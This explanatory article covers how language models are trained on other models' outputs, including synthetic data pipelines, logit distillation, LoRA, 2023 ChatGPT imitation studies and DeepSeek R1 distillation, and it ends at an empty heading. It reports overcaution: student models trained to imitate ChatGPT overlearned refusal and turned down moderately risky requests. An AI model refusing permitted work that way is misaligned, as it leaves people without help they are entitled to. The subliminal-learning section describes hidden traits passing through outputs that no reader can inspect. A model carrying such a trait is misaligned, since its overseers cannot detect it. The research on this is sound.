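# How AI models pass on behavioural traits through the training data they generate

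## Training one model on another model's outputs

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers once trained these models almost entirely on text written by people, but they now also train them on text written by other models, a practice called distillation. The model that supplies the text is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. The aim is usually to pass on skill in mathematics, programming or conversation. The student also picks up turns of phrase, preferences, mistakes and, in some experiments, tendencies that no reader could find in the text. A trait is a measurable tendency of a model, such as naming owls as its favourite animal or choosing to delete files. Since the first imitations of ChatGPT appeared in 2023, researchers have been studying which traits reach the student and how.

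### How a model learns from text

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every step, a model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the software takes a passage and shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, lowers the penalty from 1.39 to 0.69.

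Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, starts from random weights and runs over trillions of tokens. The resulting network continues text fluently but is generally not yet suited to a specific job, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In distillation, a base model is any trained network that someone turns into a teacher or a student by further training or prompting.

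Prompting does not change a model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation. The default one for Alibaba's Qwen models is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The model predicts each token from everything that precedes it, so a sentence in the system prompt can change the probabilities of every token that follows. The easiest way for a researcher to make a teacher with a known trait is to put a sentence such as "You love cats." in the system prompt. The researcher can then collect the model's answers.

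### Why developers use synthetic data

Training data written by a model is called synthetic data, and some laboratories now use very large amounts of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models whose training data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Four of the six learned from a shared corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team wanted material that is rare on the web, especially worked reasoning. People publish solutions to problems far more often than the false starts and checks that led to them. The limited supply of human text is another reason to use synthetic data. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a projection that developers will have used up the stock of public human text by about 2028. They add that generated data costs less than human annotation and lets developers control style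 and difficulty.

The gains can be large. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA generated questions and answers modelled on public datasets, then continued training an existing model for 100 billion tokens with the new material mixed in. The model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while its average in mathematics barely changed (87.6 to 87.9). NVIDIA excluded the held-out test questions but used the training portions of benchmark datasets as seeds, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format.

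A teacher model can rephrase existing text instead of supplying the facts itself. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rephrasing web pages. Most of the content in this rephrased text comes from people, but a student model can still learn the teacher's wording.

### The pipeline, with one problem followed through it

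The work usually runs in six steps: choose a teacher, write or collect prompts, generate answers, filter them, train the student and test it.

The choice of teacher is partly a legal matter because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, most commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The K2 team chose two models with downloadable weights for its mathematics data, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It took about 250 million problems from openly licensed collections to use as prompts. Computer programs had produced over 80% of these problems from templates, and many ask whether some large number is prime. This section uses a small invented example, "Is 221 prime?"

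The teacher might answer: "The square root of 221 is just under 15, so it is enough to try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. 13 × 17 = 221. No, 221 is not prime." The teacher draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a second run could word the answer differently or get it wrong.

The K2 team then filtered the answers, dropping those that did not finish within 15,500 tokens or that contained stray formatting codes. The length limit disproportionately removed answers to questions about primes and prime factors, which made up 4% of the collection but 59% of Qwen3's overlong answers and 70% of GPT-OSS's. The team did not check the solutions against reference answers. It reasoned that each token in a document is a separate lesson, and that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps. The answer about 221 therefore passes the filter, as would one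 that mistakenly called 221 prime. Other developers are stricter and run the code, compare the answers or have another model grade them.

The K2 team joined each problem, its reasoning and its answer into one document and added it to the student's pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning projects more often use a list of prompts paired with answers. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a typical recipe, which keeps the prompts from an existing dataset and replaces the answers with the teacher's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of ChatGPT and computed the training loss only on the model's side of each conversation, so that the student learned to write answers rather than user prompts. If the teacher had a system prompt, experimenters normally leave it out of the student's training data.

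Suppose the student has read as far as "13 × 17 =" and gives "221" a probability of 0.25. The penalty is 1.39, and the update raises that probability. The same kind of penalty and update apply to the phrase "it is enough to try" a few tokens earlier, because the penalty has no term that separates arithmetic from phrasing. The student is therefore learning to imitate the writer, including habits that come in the same tokens as the skill the developer wants.

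Researchers can test a skill by giving the student problems that were not in its training data. Testing for a trait takes more care because the interesting questions are about something the data never mentioned. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked each student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each and measured how often it named the target animal. This rate means little without a comparison, because models favour some animals even before this training. Researchers usually compare the student with the base model before this training and with a second student whose teacher had a neutral system prompt.

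### Training on text or on probabilities

In the methods described so far, the student is trained only on the tokens that the teacher generated. A developer who runs the teacher on their own machines can also record the probabilities it assigned to the possible tokens at each step, and train the student to match them. This is called logit distillation, after logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities.

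Take two teachers completing the sentence "My favourite animal is the", in a world with three possible tokens.

| Next token | Teacher A | Teacher B | What the text records if the choice is "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| cat | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |
| owl | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |

Teacher B is ten times as likely as teacher A to say "owl". Half the time, though, each of them writes "dog", and then their texts are identical. Now let B be the teacher, and let the student start with A's probabilities. Training on the word "dog" costs the student 0.69, and it would cost the same 0.69 if the student already matched B perfectly. The single word contains nothing about owls. Logit distillation compares the whole columns instead, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums q × ln(q/p) over the tokens, with q for the teacher's probability and p for the student's:

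0.50 × ln(0.50/0.50) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.48) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.02) ≈ 0 − 0.14 + 0.46 = 0.32

The result is zero only when the two columns agree, so here training pushes the student to raise the probability of "owl" and lower that of "cat", and it does so at every position in every document. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the full distribution as a richer signal than the chosen tokens. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) uses the established term "dark knowledge" for the information in a teacher's probabilities about the options it did not choose.

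A single token of text carries less information than the full set of probabilities, but a large enough sample of text can recover them. If teacher B completes the sentence a thousand times, "owl" will appear about 200 times, against about 20 for teacher A. A small shift in a teacher's probabilities can therefore be invisible in any single answer but still present in the dataset as a whole, which matters a good deal for traits that nobody can see.

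Companies that sell access to a model generally let customers send prompts and read answers but withhold the weights and next-token probabilities. Distilling such a model therefore means training another model to imitate its text. Gudibande and colleagues studied copies of ChatGPT made this way.

Developers also have to choose which model generates the text that the student trains on. In the pipeline above, the teacher generates it in advance. The student therefore trains on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own, including any bad sentences, and the errors compound over a long task. One remedy is to have the student generate the text and the teacher score each token. NVIDIA finished training *Nemotron 3 Ultra* this way, with more than ten specialised teachers scoring one student's output.

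### Changing all the weights or a few

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. That is expensive for a large network, and each fine-tuned version takes up as much storage as the original. Many developers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and learns a correction to add to it:

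W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added. The developer sets r, called the rank, and the constant α scales the correction. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero at first and the student begins as an exact copy of the base model.

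Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, LoRA's matrices A and B each hold 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the full count. A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096, so whatever the student learns in that matrix has to act through those 8 numbers. Raising the rank loosens this restriction, and at the highest ranks LoRA comes close to full fine-tuning.

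Despite this restriction, Hu and colleagues matched or beat full fine-tuning with LoRA on several language benchmarks. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, they cut the file stored for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA is also common in experiments on inherited traits. For example, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) train their students at rank 8 with α = 32, which multiplies the correction by four. Researchers disagree about how far the results of such experiments depend on LoRA.

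### Two ways for a trait to travel

A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher through what the teacher's text says, or through statistical patterns in the text that are unrelated to its meaning. Both routes differ from model collapse, in which successive models train on one another's output and gradually lose rare words, facts and viewpoints.

Anyone who reads enough of the data can see traits in its content. Of the programming exercises GPT-OSS wrote for the K2 team, 73% ended with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. A student trained on millions of such exercises would presumably have learned to wish people luck, so the team deleted the phrase. Style is harder to remove. The team also found the reasoning style of language models monotonous and sometimes unnatural, and had GPT-OSS rewrite Qwen3's solutions as study guides and dialogues, which dilutes Qwen3's style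 but adds GPT-OSS's.

A teacher model can pass on a trait through patterns that a reader can't find in its outputs, because they are unrelated to the content. For example, a system prompt about cats can shift the probabilities of words, digits and punctuation that have no connection with cats. A student trained on enough of the output will absorb those shifts, and sometimes the trait with them. This is called subliminal learning. In its best-known demonstration, from July 2025, students picked up a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) divides the process into two stages. The teacher leaves a statistical signal in its outputs, and the student then acquires the trait by training on them. Deleting every mention of the trait, as the K2 team did with "Good luck!", does not prevent either stage.

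A phrase can pass to any student, but this second route, subliminal learning, seems to work mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Blank and colleagues take this as a sign that the data hold traces specific to one model. If so, the students in *K2-Horizon* should be fairly safe from subliminal learning. Three of them copy the layer counts and widths of Qwen3 models, but they started from their own random weights. A developer who fine-tunes a model on answers from a differently prompted copy of the same model doesn't have this protection.

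## 2023: Copies of ChatGPT that matched its style but not its knowledge

In late February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers only. About a week later someone leaked the weights. LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions, the ability that had made OpenAI's ChatGPT famous three months earlier. But anyone could collect ChatGPT's answers and fine-tune LLaMA on them. Researchers use the term "imitation" for this kind of distillation, which relies only on the text a proprietary model produces. For a few months that spring, many people thought imitation would let cheap open models catch up with expensive closed ones.

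### Alpaca, Vicuna and the memo

Stanford's Alpaca came first, on 13 March. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions that people had written and answered. They used text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 similar instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

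Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca often hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as fact, and seemed to do so more than its teacher, text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been true since 1974. They also noticed that Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's, because text-davinci-003 wrote short answers.

LMSYS, a group of students and academics at several universities, released Vicuna on 30 March. They trained it on 70,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing ChatGPT's replies. Training the 13-billion-weight version cost about $300. LMSYS claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of *Vicuna* (2023), but the note for the asterisk described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, marked both models' answers to 80 questions, giving each answer a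 score out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. Some of the questions were about mathematics and programming, and LMSYS admitted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging those answers.

In an internal memo in early April, a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, argued that Google had "no secret sauce" and that the best of the cheap models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it.

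One of Sernau's examples was Koala, a LLaMA student from the University of California, Berkeley. In a blind test with about 100 crowd workers, Koala tied with or beat ChatGPT more than half the time. The memo did not mention that Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, had also raised the concern that small models might pick up the confident style of large ones before their accuracy. They wrote that this should be studied, and the same group did so within weeks.

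### Broad and narrow imitation

In a study published in May, Gudibande and colleagues trained a series of student models on ChatGPT's answers. They started from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and the LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data.

The researchers tried two kinds of imitation. Broad imitation aims to copy the teacher across everything that users might ask. Its dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. Narrow imitation aims to copy the teacher on a single task, in this case trivia. To build its dataset, NQ-synthetic, the researchers took ten questions from a benchmark called Natural Questions, such as "name of the bird in the lion king" (Zazu). They showed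 ChatGPT five of these at a time and asked for more like them, until they had 6,000.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad students with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. For each prompt, three workers saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one or called it a draw, and the majority decided. The researchers left out programming and non-English prompts because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably. They also ran three automatic benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Natural Questions tests short facts of the kind found on Wikipedia, and HumanEval asks for small programs.

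The workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Because ties count in the student's favour, even a model identical to ChatGPT would score above 50%. Still, the result is impressive for a model that cost so little to fine-tune. The ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added imitation data.

The benchmarks gave a very different picture. Broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model on any of the three, however much data the student had seen, and on some it made the student worse. The scores on Natural Questions, in percent and without examples in the prompt, show both kinds of imitation:

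| Base model | No imitation | Broad (ShareGPT-Mix) | Narrow (NQ-synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, and the larger base model scored 20. Training that base model on 6,000 short examples of a narrow task raised its score to 27, while training it on tens of thousands of real conversations on a broad range of topics lowered it to 15.

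It looks as though the student already had the facts it needed, and much of what NQ-synthetic taught it was the kind of answer the benchmark required. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) had tested the same base models on the same benchmark with solved examples in the prompt and no further training. Five examples brought the 7B model to 22.0 and the 13B model to 28.1, about what narrow imitation achieved. With 64 examples the 13B model reached 31.9, slightly above ChatGPT's score with no examples. The two teams' test conditions may have differed in detail.

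Format may also explain part of the damage from broad imitation. The benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so a student that has learned to reply in full sentences could lose marks for correct answers. Gudibande and colleagues blamed the losses on a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. But format can't be the full explanation, because broad imitation didn't help on Natural Questions even when the prompt contained three examples and asked for one or two words.

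The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a year after the first version, added a test where broad imitation did help. Models summarised news articles and were scored by how many words each summary shared with one written by a person. The 13B base model scored 27.3, the broad student 30.7, a student trained only on ChatGPT's summaries 33.6, and ChatGPT 39.9. One would expect imitation to help with this task, because the facts are in the article and the model mostly needs to know what a summary should look like.

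Changing the base model made more difference than adding data. Benchmark scores and the workers' ratings both rose steadily from the smallest base model to the largest. The smallest was a GPT-2 and the other two were LLaMAs with different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers said they were using size as a stand-in for quality. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of a dozen fine-tuning datasets, made a better-matched comparison by training four base models of nearly equal size, just under 7 billion weights, on the same mixture of human and GPT-written data. Their MMLU scores ranged from 32.6 (OPT, an earlier Meta model) to 49.2 (LLaMA-2).

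### What the crowd workers missed

One question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. REINFORCE adjusts the program according to the total reward it collected. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good the current situation is and so makes the adjustments less erratic. ChatGPT explained this more or less correctly.

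The student's answer looks just like ChatGPT's. It has an opening paragraph, a list of differences, and a closing paragraph that starts with "Overall" and adds a sensible-sounding remark that the choice depends on the problem. But the list wrongly describes REINFORCE as having a separate critic for each action, in contrast to the single critic of actor-critic methods. REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate. A crowd worker without a background in machine learning would have needed to do some reading to find this out.

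To measure the resemblance, the researchers compared the 13B students' answers with ChatGPT's. They also asked ChatGPT the same question twice and compared its two answers, which gives a rough ceiling for how closely a student could match it.

| Measure | Base LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
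| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After 150 million tokens, the student was about as likely as ChatGPT to use a list where ChatGPT had used one. Most of the change had come by 20 million tokens, when the student's tone was already as authoritative as it would get and its word overlap had risen 70% of the way to the ceiling. Some of this was a base model learning to answer questions, which any set of well-written answers would have taught it. The lists and summary paragraphs more clearly came from ChatGPT.

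Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more often than the crowd workers did, but its ratings also stayed flat as the imitation data grew. *How Far Can Camels Go?* found a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-4's verdicts on the student models and the average number of different tokens in their answers. The paper says GPT-4 was probably not just counting words, but a correlation that high means that students with longer, more varied answers tended to do better. The 90% in Vicuna's title and the 70% from the crowd workers should therefore be read as measures of how much the students sounded like ChatGPT.

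### Refusals came along too

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid offensive text and to refuse some requests. The Berkeley student models acquired this behaviour, though nobody had set out to teach it to them. On prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, Gudibande and colleagues found that the models' output became less toxic as they trained on more imitation data, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The researchers thought this useful because it spares developers the expense of paying people to write examples of this behaviour.

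The students did not copy ChatGPT very exactly, though. In a similar test in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the 13B LLaMA produced toxic text 82.6% of the time and ChatGPT 27.7%, but a student trained to imitate ChatGPT on ShareGPT conversations did so only 2.5% of the time. The researchers guessed that their students had overlearned refusal and turned down anything even moderately risky, whereas ChatGPT balanced refusing against being helpful. Imitating ChatGPT does not explain the whole drop, because a student trained on conversations written by volunteers also fell to 5.2%.

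This is early evidence that behaviour is easier to copy than knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company is fairly safe from imitators if its advantage lies in a strong base model, but not if it lies in fine-tuning data. If two companies had equally good base models, either could cheaply reproduce the other's persona.

### Was there simply too little data?

Gudibande and colleagues attributed the gap in knowledge to the amount of training data. They argued that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and a modest set of its answers could not make up the difference. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an imitation dataset much closer in size to the pretraining data. Meta pretrained the 7B and 13B LLaMA models on a trillion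 tokens, more than 6,000 times the size of the largest imitation dataset.

If the explanation is right, more data should eventually help, and there is some sign that it does. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the Vicuna team reported MMLU scores for 7B students trained on different amounts of ShareGPT text. The base model scored 35.2. A student trained on 4.8 million tokens scored 37.3, one trained on 184 million scored 44.1, and one trained on 370 million scored 47.1. The students picked up the style much sooner. GPT-4 rated the base model's conversation 2.74 out of 10, and the rating rose to 5.95 with the first 4.8 million tokens and was 6.00 with 370 million.

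This contradicts the finding that broad imitation brings no benchmark gain, as does *How Far Can Camels Go?* In that paper, training the 13B LLaMA on ShareGPT raised its score on MMLU from 42.3 to 49.3, on school mathematics from 14.5 to 27.0 and on programming from 28.6 to 34.1, although its score on a test in other languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5. All three teams used LLaMA models and conversations from the same website, and it isn't clear why the Berkeley models didn't improve. The claim that imitation teaches nothing measurable looks too strong.

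But a student can improve on a benchmark without gaining knowledge from its teacher. The same study trained students on Flan V2, a collection of older language tasks without any ChatGPT text, and they scored 50.6 on MMLU, slightly better than with ShareGPT. Training on human-written reasoning steps raised the mathematics score to 40.0. These students can't have learned anything from ChatGPT, so much of ShareGPT's benefit probably also came from practice at answering questions. In programming, however, the mixture of human-written datasets lowered the score to 25.0, so the GPT-written data seem to have supplied something that the human data lacked. Every student still remained well behind ChatGPT, which scored 67.9 on MMLU and 88.4 in programming.

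Gudibande and colleagues also suspected that imitating a better-informed teacher might teach a student to guess, because the student trains on answers it has no basis for knowing. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each trivia question to the model many times, classed the fact as unknown if the right answer never came up, and then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and once it had learned them, it did worse on questions about other facts. When it was fine-tuned on unknown facts alone, its accuracy was 37.5% if training stopped at the best moment and 25.8% if training ran for 50 passes through the data. With facts that the model had sometimes got right, the figures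 were 43.6% and 43.2%.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly damaged the model's knowledge of the old ones, while the model learned the new facts slowly. Both studies support the idea that fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge, but they don't explain as well why the Berkeley student models got worse at trivia. Those models trained on their data only once, and Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did little harm until the model had made many passes and learned them. The conflict of formats seems a likelier cause, though the models and datasets are too different to be sure.

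### How far the result reaches

The study used one teacher, and its largest student had 13 billion weights, which was small even in 2023, and a base model that was weak by later standards. Answers in the narrow trivia dataset were a few words long, and the broad data were whatever users had chosen to post, so neither dataset was designed to show a student how to work through a problem. The 2024 version added a school mathematics benchmark with step-by-step solutions in the prompt, and broad imitation didn't help there either. But showing a model solutions in the prompt is different from training it on thousands of them.

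Gudibande and colleagues also noted that ChatGPT might have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, which would make the gap look larger than it was. They had used the teacher only as a source of text to copy, though it could also have graded the student's own attempts, and better-chosen prompts might have made the data more effective. They softened their conclusion slightly between versions. In 2023 they called imitation a false promise outright, but in 2024 they began by granting that it was useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

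At the end of June 2023, three months after Alpaca, Fu (2023) wrote that people were beginning to recognise the problems with training LLaMA on ChatGPT's data. From 2024 onwards, developers had much more success with students trained on long reasoning traces. However, according to *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang still attributed much of the gain in smaller students to copied style.

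## 2024 to 2026: What imitation of stronger models can and cannot transfer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six smaller models fine-tuned on text written by R1. The smallest had 1.5 billion weights, no more than the GPT-2 model that had gained little from imitating ChatGPT in 2023, yet it solved three times as many problems as OpenAI's GPT-4o on a hard mathematics competition. Imitation could evidently pass on more than style, but researchers still disagree about whether the imitating models learn new skills or make better use of skills they already had.

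### What changed after 2023

The student models of 2023 trained mostly on finished answers. R1 writes out its working before it answers, and DeepSeek kept that working, known as a reasoning trace, in the training data. In one example the model tries a geometric picture, switches to calculus, reaches a formula, writes that it "seems too simplified" and rechecks its steps before answering. A student that sees only the answer has to learn to jump there from the question. *Position* (2026), a paper on business uses of language models, argues that this encourages shortcuts that fail on longer or rearranged versions of the same problem. A trace breaks the jump into steps small enough for the student to imitate.

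Developers also began to check the teacher's answers. *HEAL* (2026) describes rejection sampling, in which the student trains only on answers that pass a quality check. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can do the checking.

The base models had also become much better. The 13B LLaMA of 2023 solved 14.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a popular student in 2025, solved 84% of a harder set before any training on R1's traces.

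### DeepSeek's distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, making two or three passes over the data. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, GPQA tests science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

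| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

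The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science, where a model needs to know more facts. The 2023 finding still holds to that extent.

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32B model could have reached the same level without a teacher, by giving the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts and software rewards the correct ones. Each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 attempts are correct and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, whereas a model trained on R1's answers can still learn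 from it if R1 has solved it.

Reinforcement learning took the 32B model to 47.0 on AIME 2024, far short of the distilled student's 72.6. *DAPO* (2025) used a better recipe than DeepSeek's and reached 50 from the same base model in half as many steps, but most of the gap remained.

But distillation takes little computing only if the teacher has already been trained. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek reported using about 142,000 GPU-hours for R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero, plus 5,000 to produce the fine-tuning data.

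The AIME 2024 scores probably overstate the students' ability somewhat. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) retested the distilled 32B model, which scored 70% and 75% on AIME 2024 in runs with two random seeds, but only about 50% on AIME 2025. R1 dropped much less, averaging 11.3 out of 15 (75%) on a 2025 AIME exam. The newer problems may have been harder in a way that hurts weaker models most, or some of the 2024 problems may have been in the students' training data. Even so, 50% is far above GPT-4o's score on the 2024 problems.

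### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how little data would be enough. They collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They then chose 1,000 of these questions. To select most of the 1,000, they threw out every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked from 50 subjects with a preference for long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

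The student's score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME 2024, from 84.0 to 92.6 on MATH-500 and from 49.0 to 56.6 on GPQA. The teacher scored 60.0 on AIME. The researchers then used software to block the marker that ended the student's reasoning and insert the word "Wait" in its place. This raised the student's AIME score to 56.7, or two more problems out of 30.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the training set correct. The team deliberately kept the wrong ones to capture the process of reasoning. Training on all 59,000 examples raised the AIME score to 53.3%, only one more problem solved, while training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%. The student was probably not learning mainly mathematics from this data. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already gained the ability to reason in pretraining and that their fine-tuning "just activates it".

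The same recipe works badly on small models. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that after training on the thousand examples, a student with 1.5 billion weights solved 7% of AIME problems and one with 7 billion solved 10%. DeepSeek's distilled models of the same sizes solved 40% and 37%. DeepSeek had started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so the amount of data isn't the only difference. Still, the results fit the idea that a thousand examples can bring out a skill the model already has but can't teach it a new one.

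### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

Scores from single attempts can't show whether training adds a new skill or only brings out one the base model already had. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in a hundred tries. It will nearly always fail on a single attempt, so training that raises the rate to one in two will look like a new skill. But with 256 tries, the base model would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving the problem at least once, whereas more tries wouldn't help with a problem it can't solve at all. So if training only brings out existing skill, the base model should catch up with the student when both get many attempts.

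*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this test, known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when given many attempts. On one benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Distilled models, by contrast, often solved problems that their base models did not. Because a model can guess correctly by luck over so many attempts, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had got right. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound.

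Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to isolate what a student learns from a stronger model's style of reasoning. They had a 1.5B Qwen model answer 7,500 training questions 256 times each and dropped every question it never got right. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, then wrote solutions to the remaining questions, and the 1.5B model trained on up to four correct ones for each. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up when given many attempts per question. The trained model also never solved 7 of the 18 hard problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's student of the same size lost only 2 of those 18. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512.

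Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. In their experiment, the student that trained only on familiar questions gained accuracy without gaining range, which supports this conclusion. The evidence that new knowledge does widen the range is weaker, because they didn't measure what DeepSeek's student knew. That student also had a different teacher, harder questions and at least 25 times as many examples, and any of these could explain its lead. On AIME, the lead amounts to four problems out of 30.

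The test could also make a distilled student appear to have a wider range when it has only learned to think for longer, even if it is given many attempts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning raised pass@k on factual questions, in some cases nearly doubling it. Switching on reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, so the weights must already have contained the facts.

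### Invented facts and invented skills

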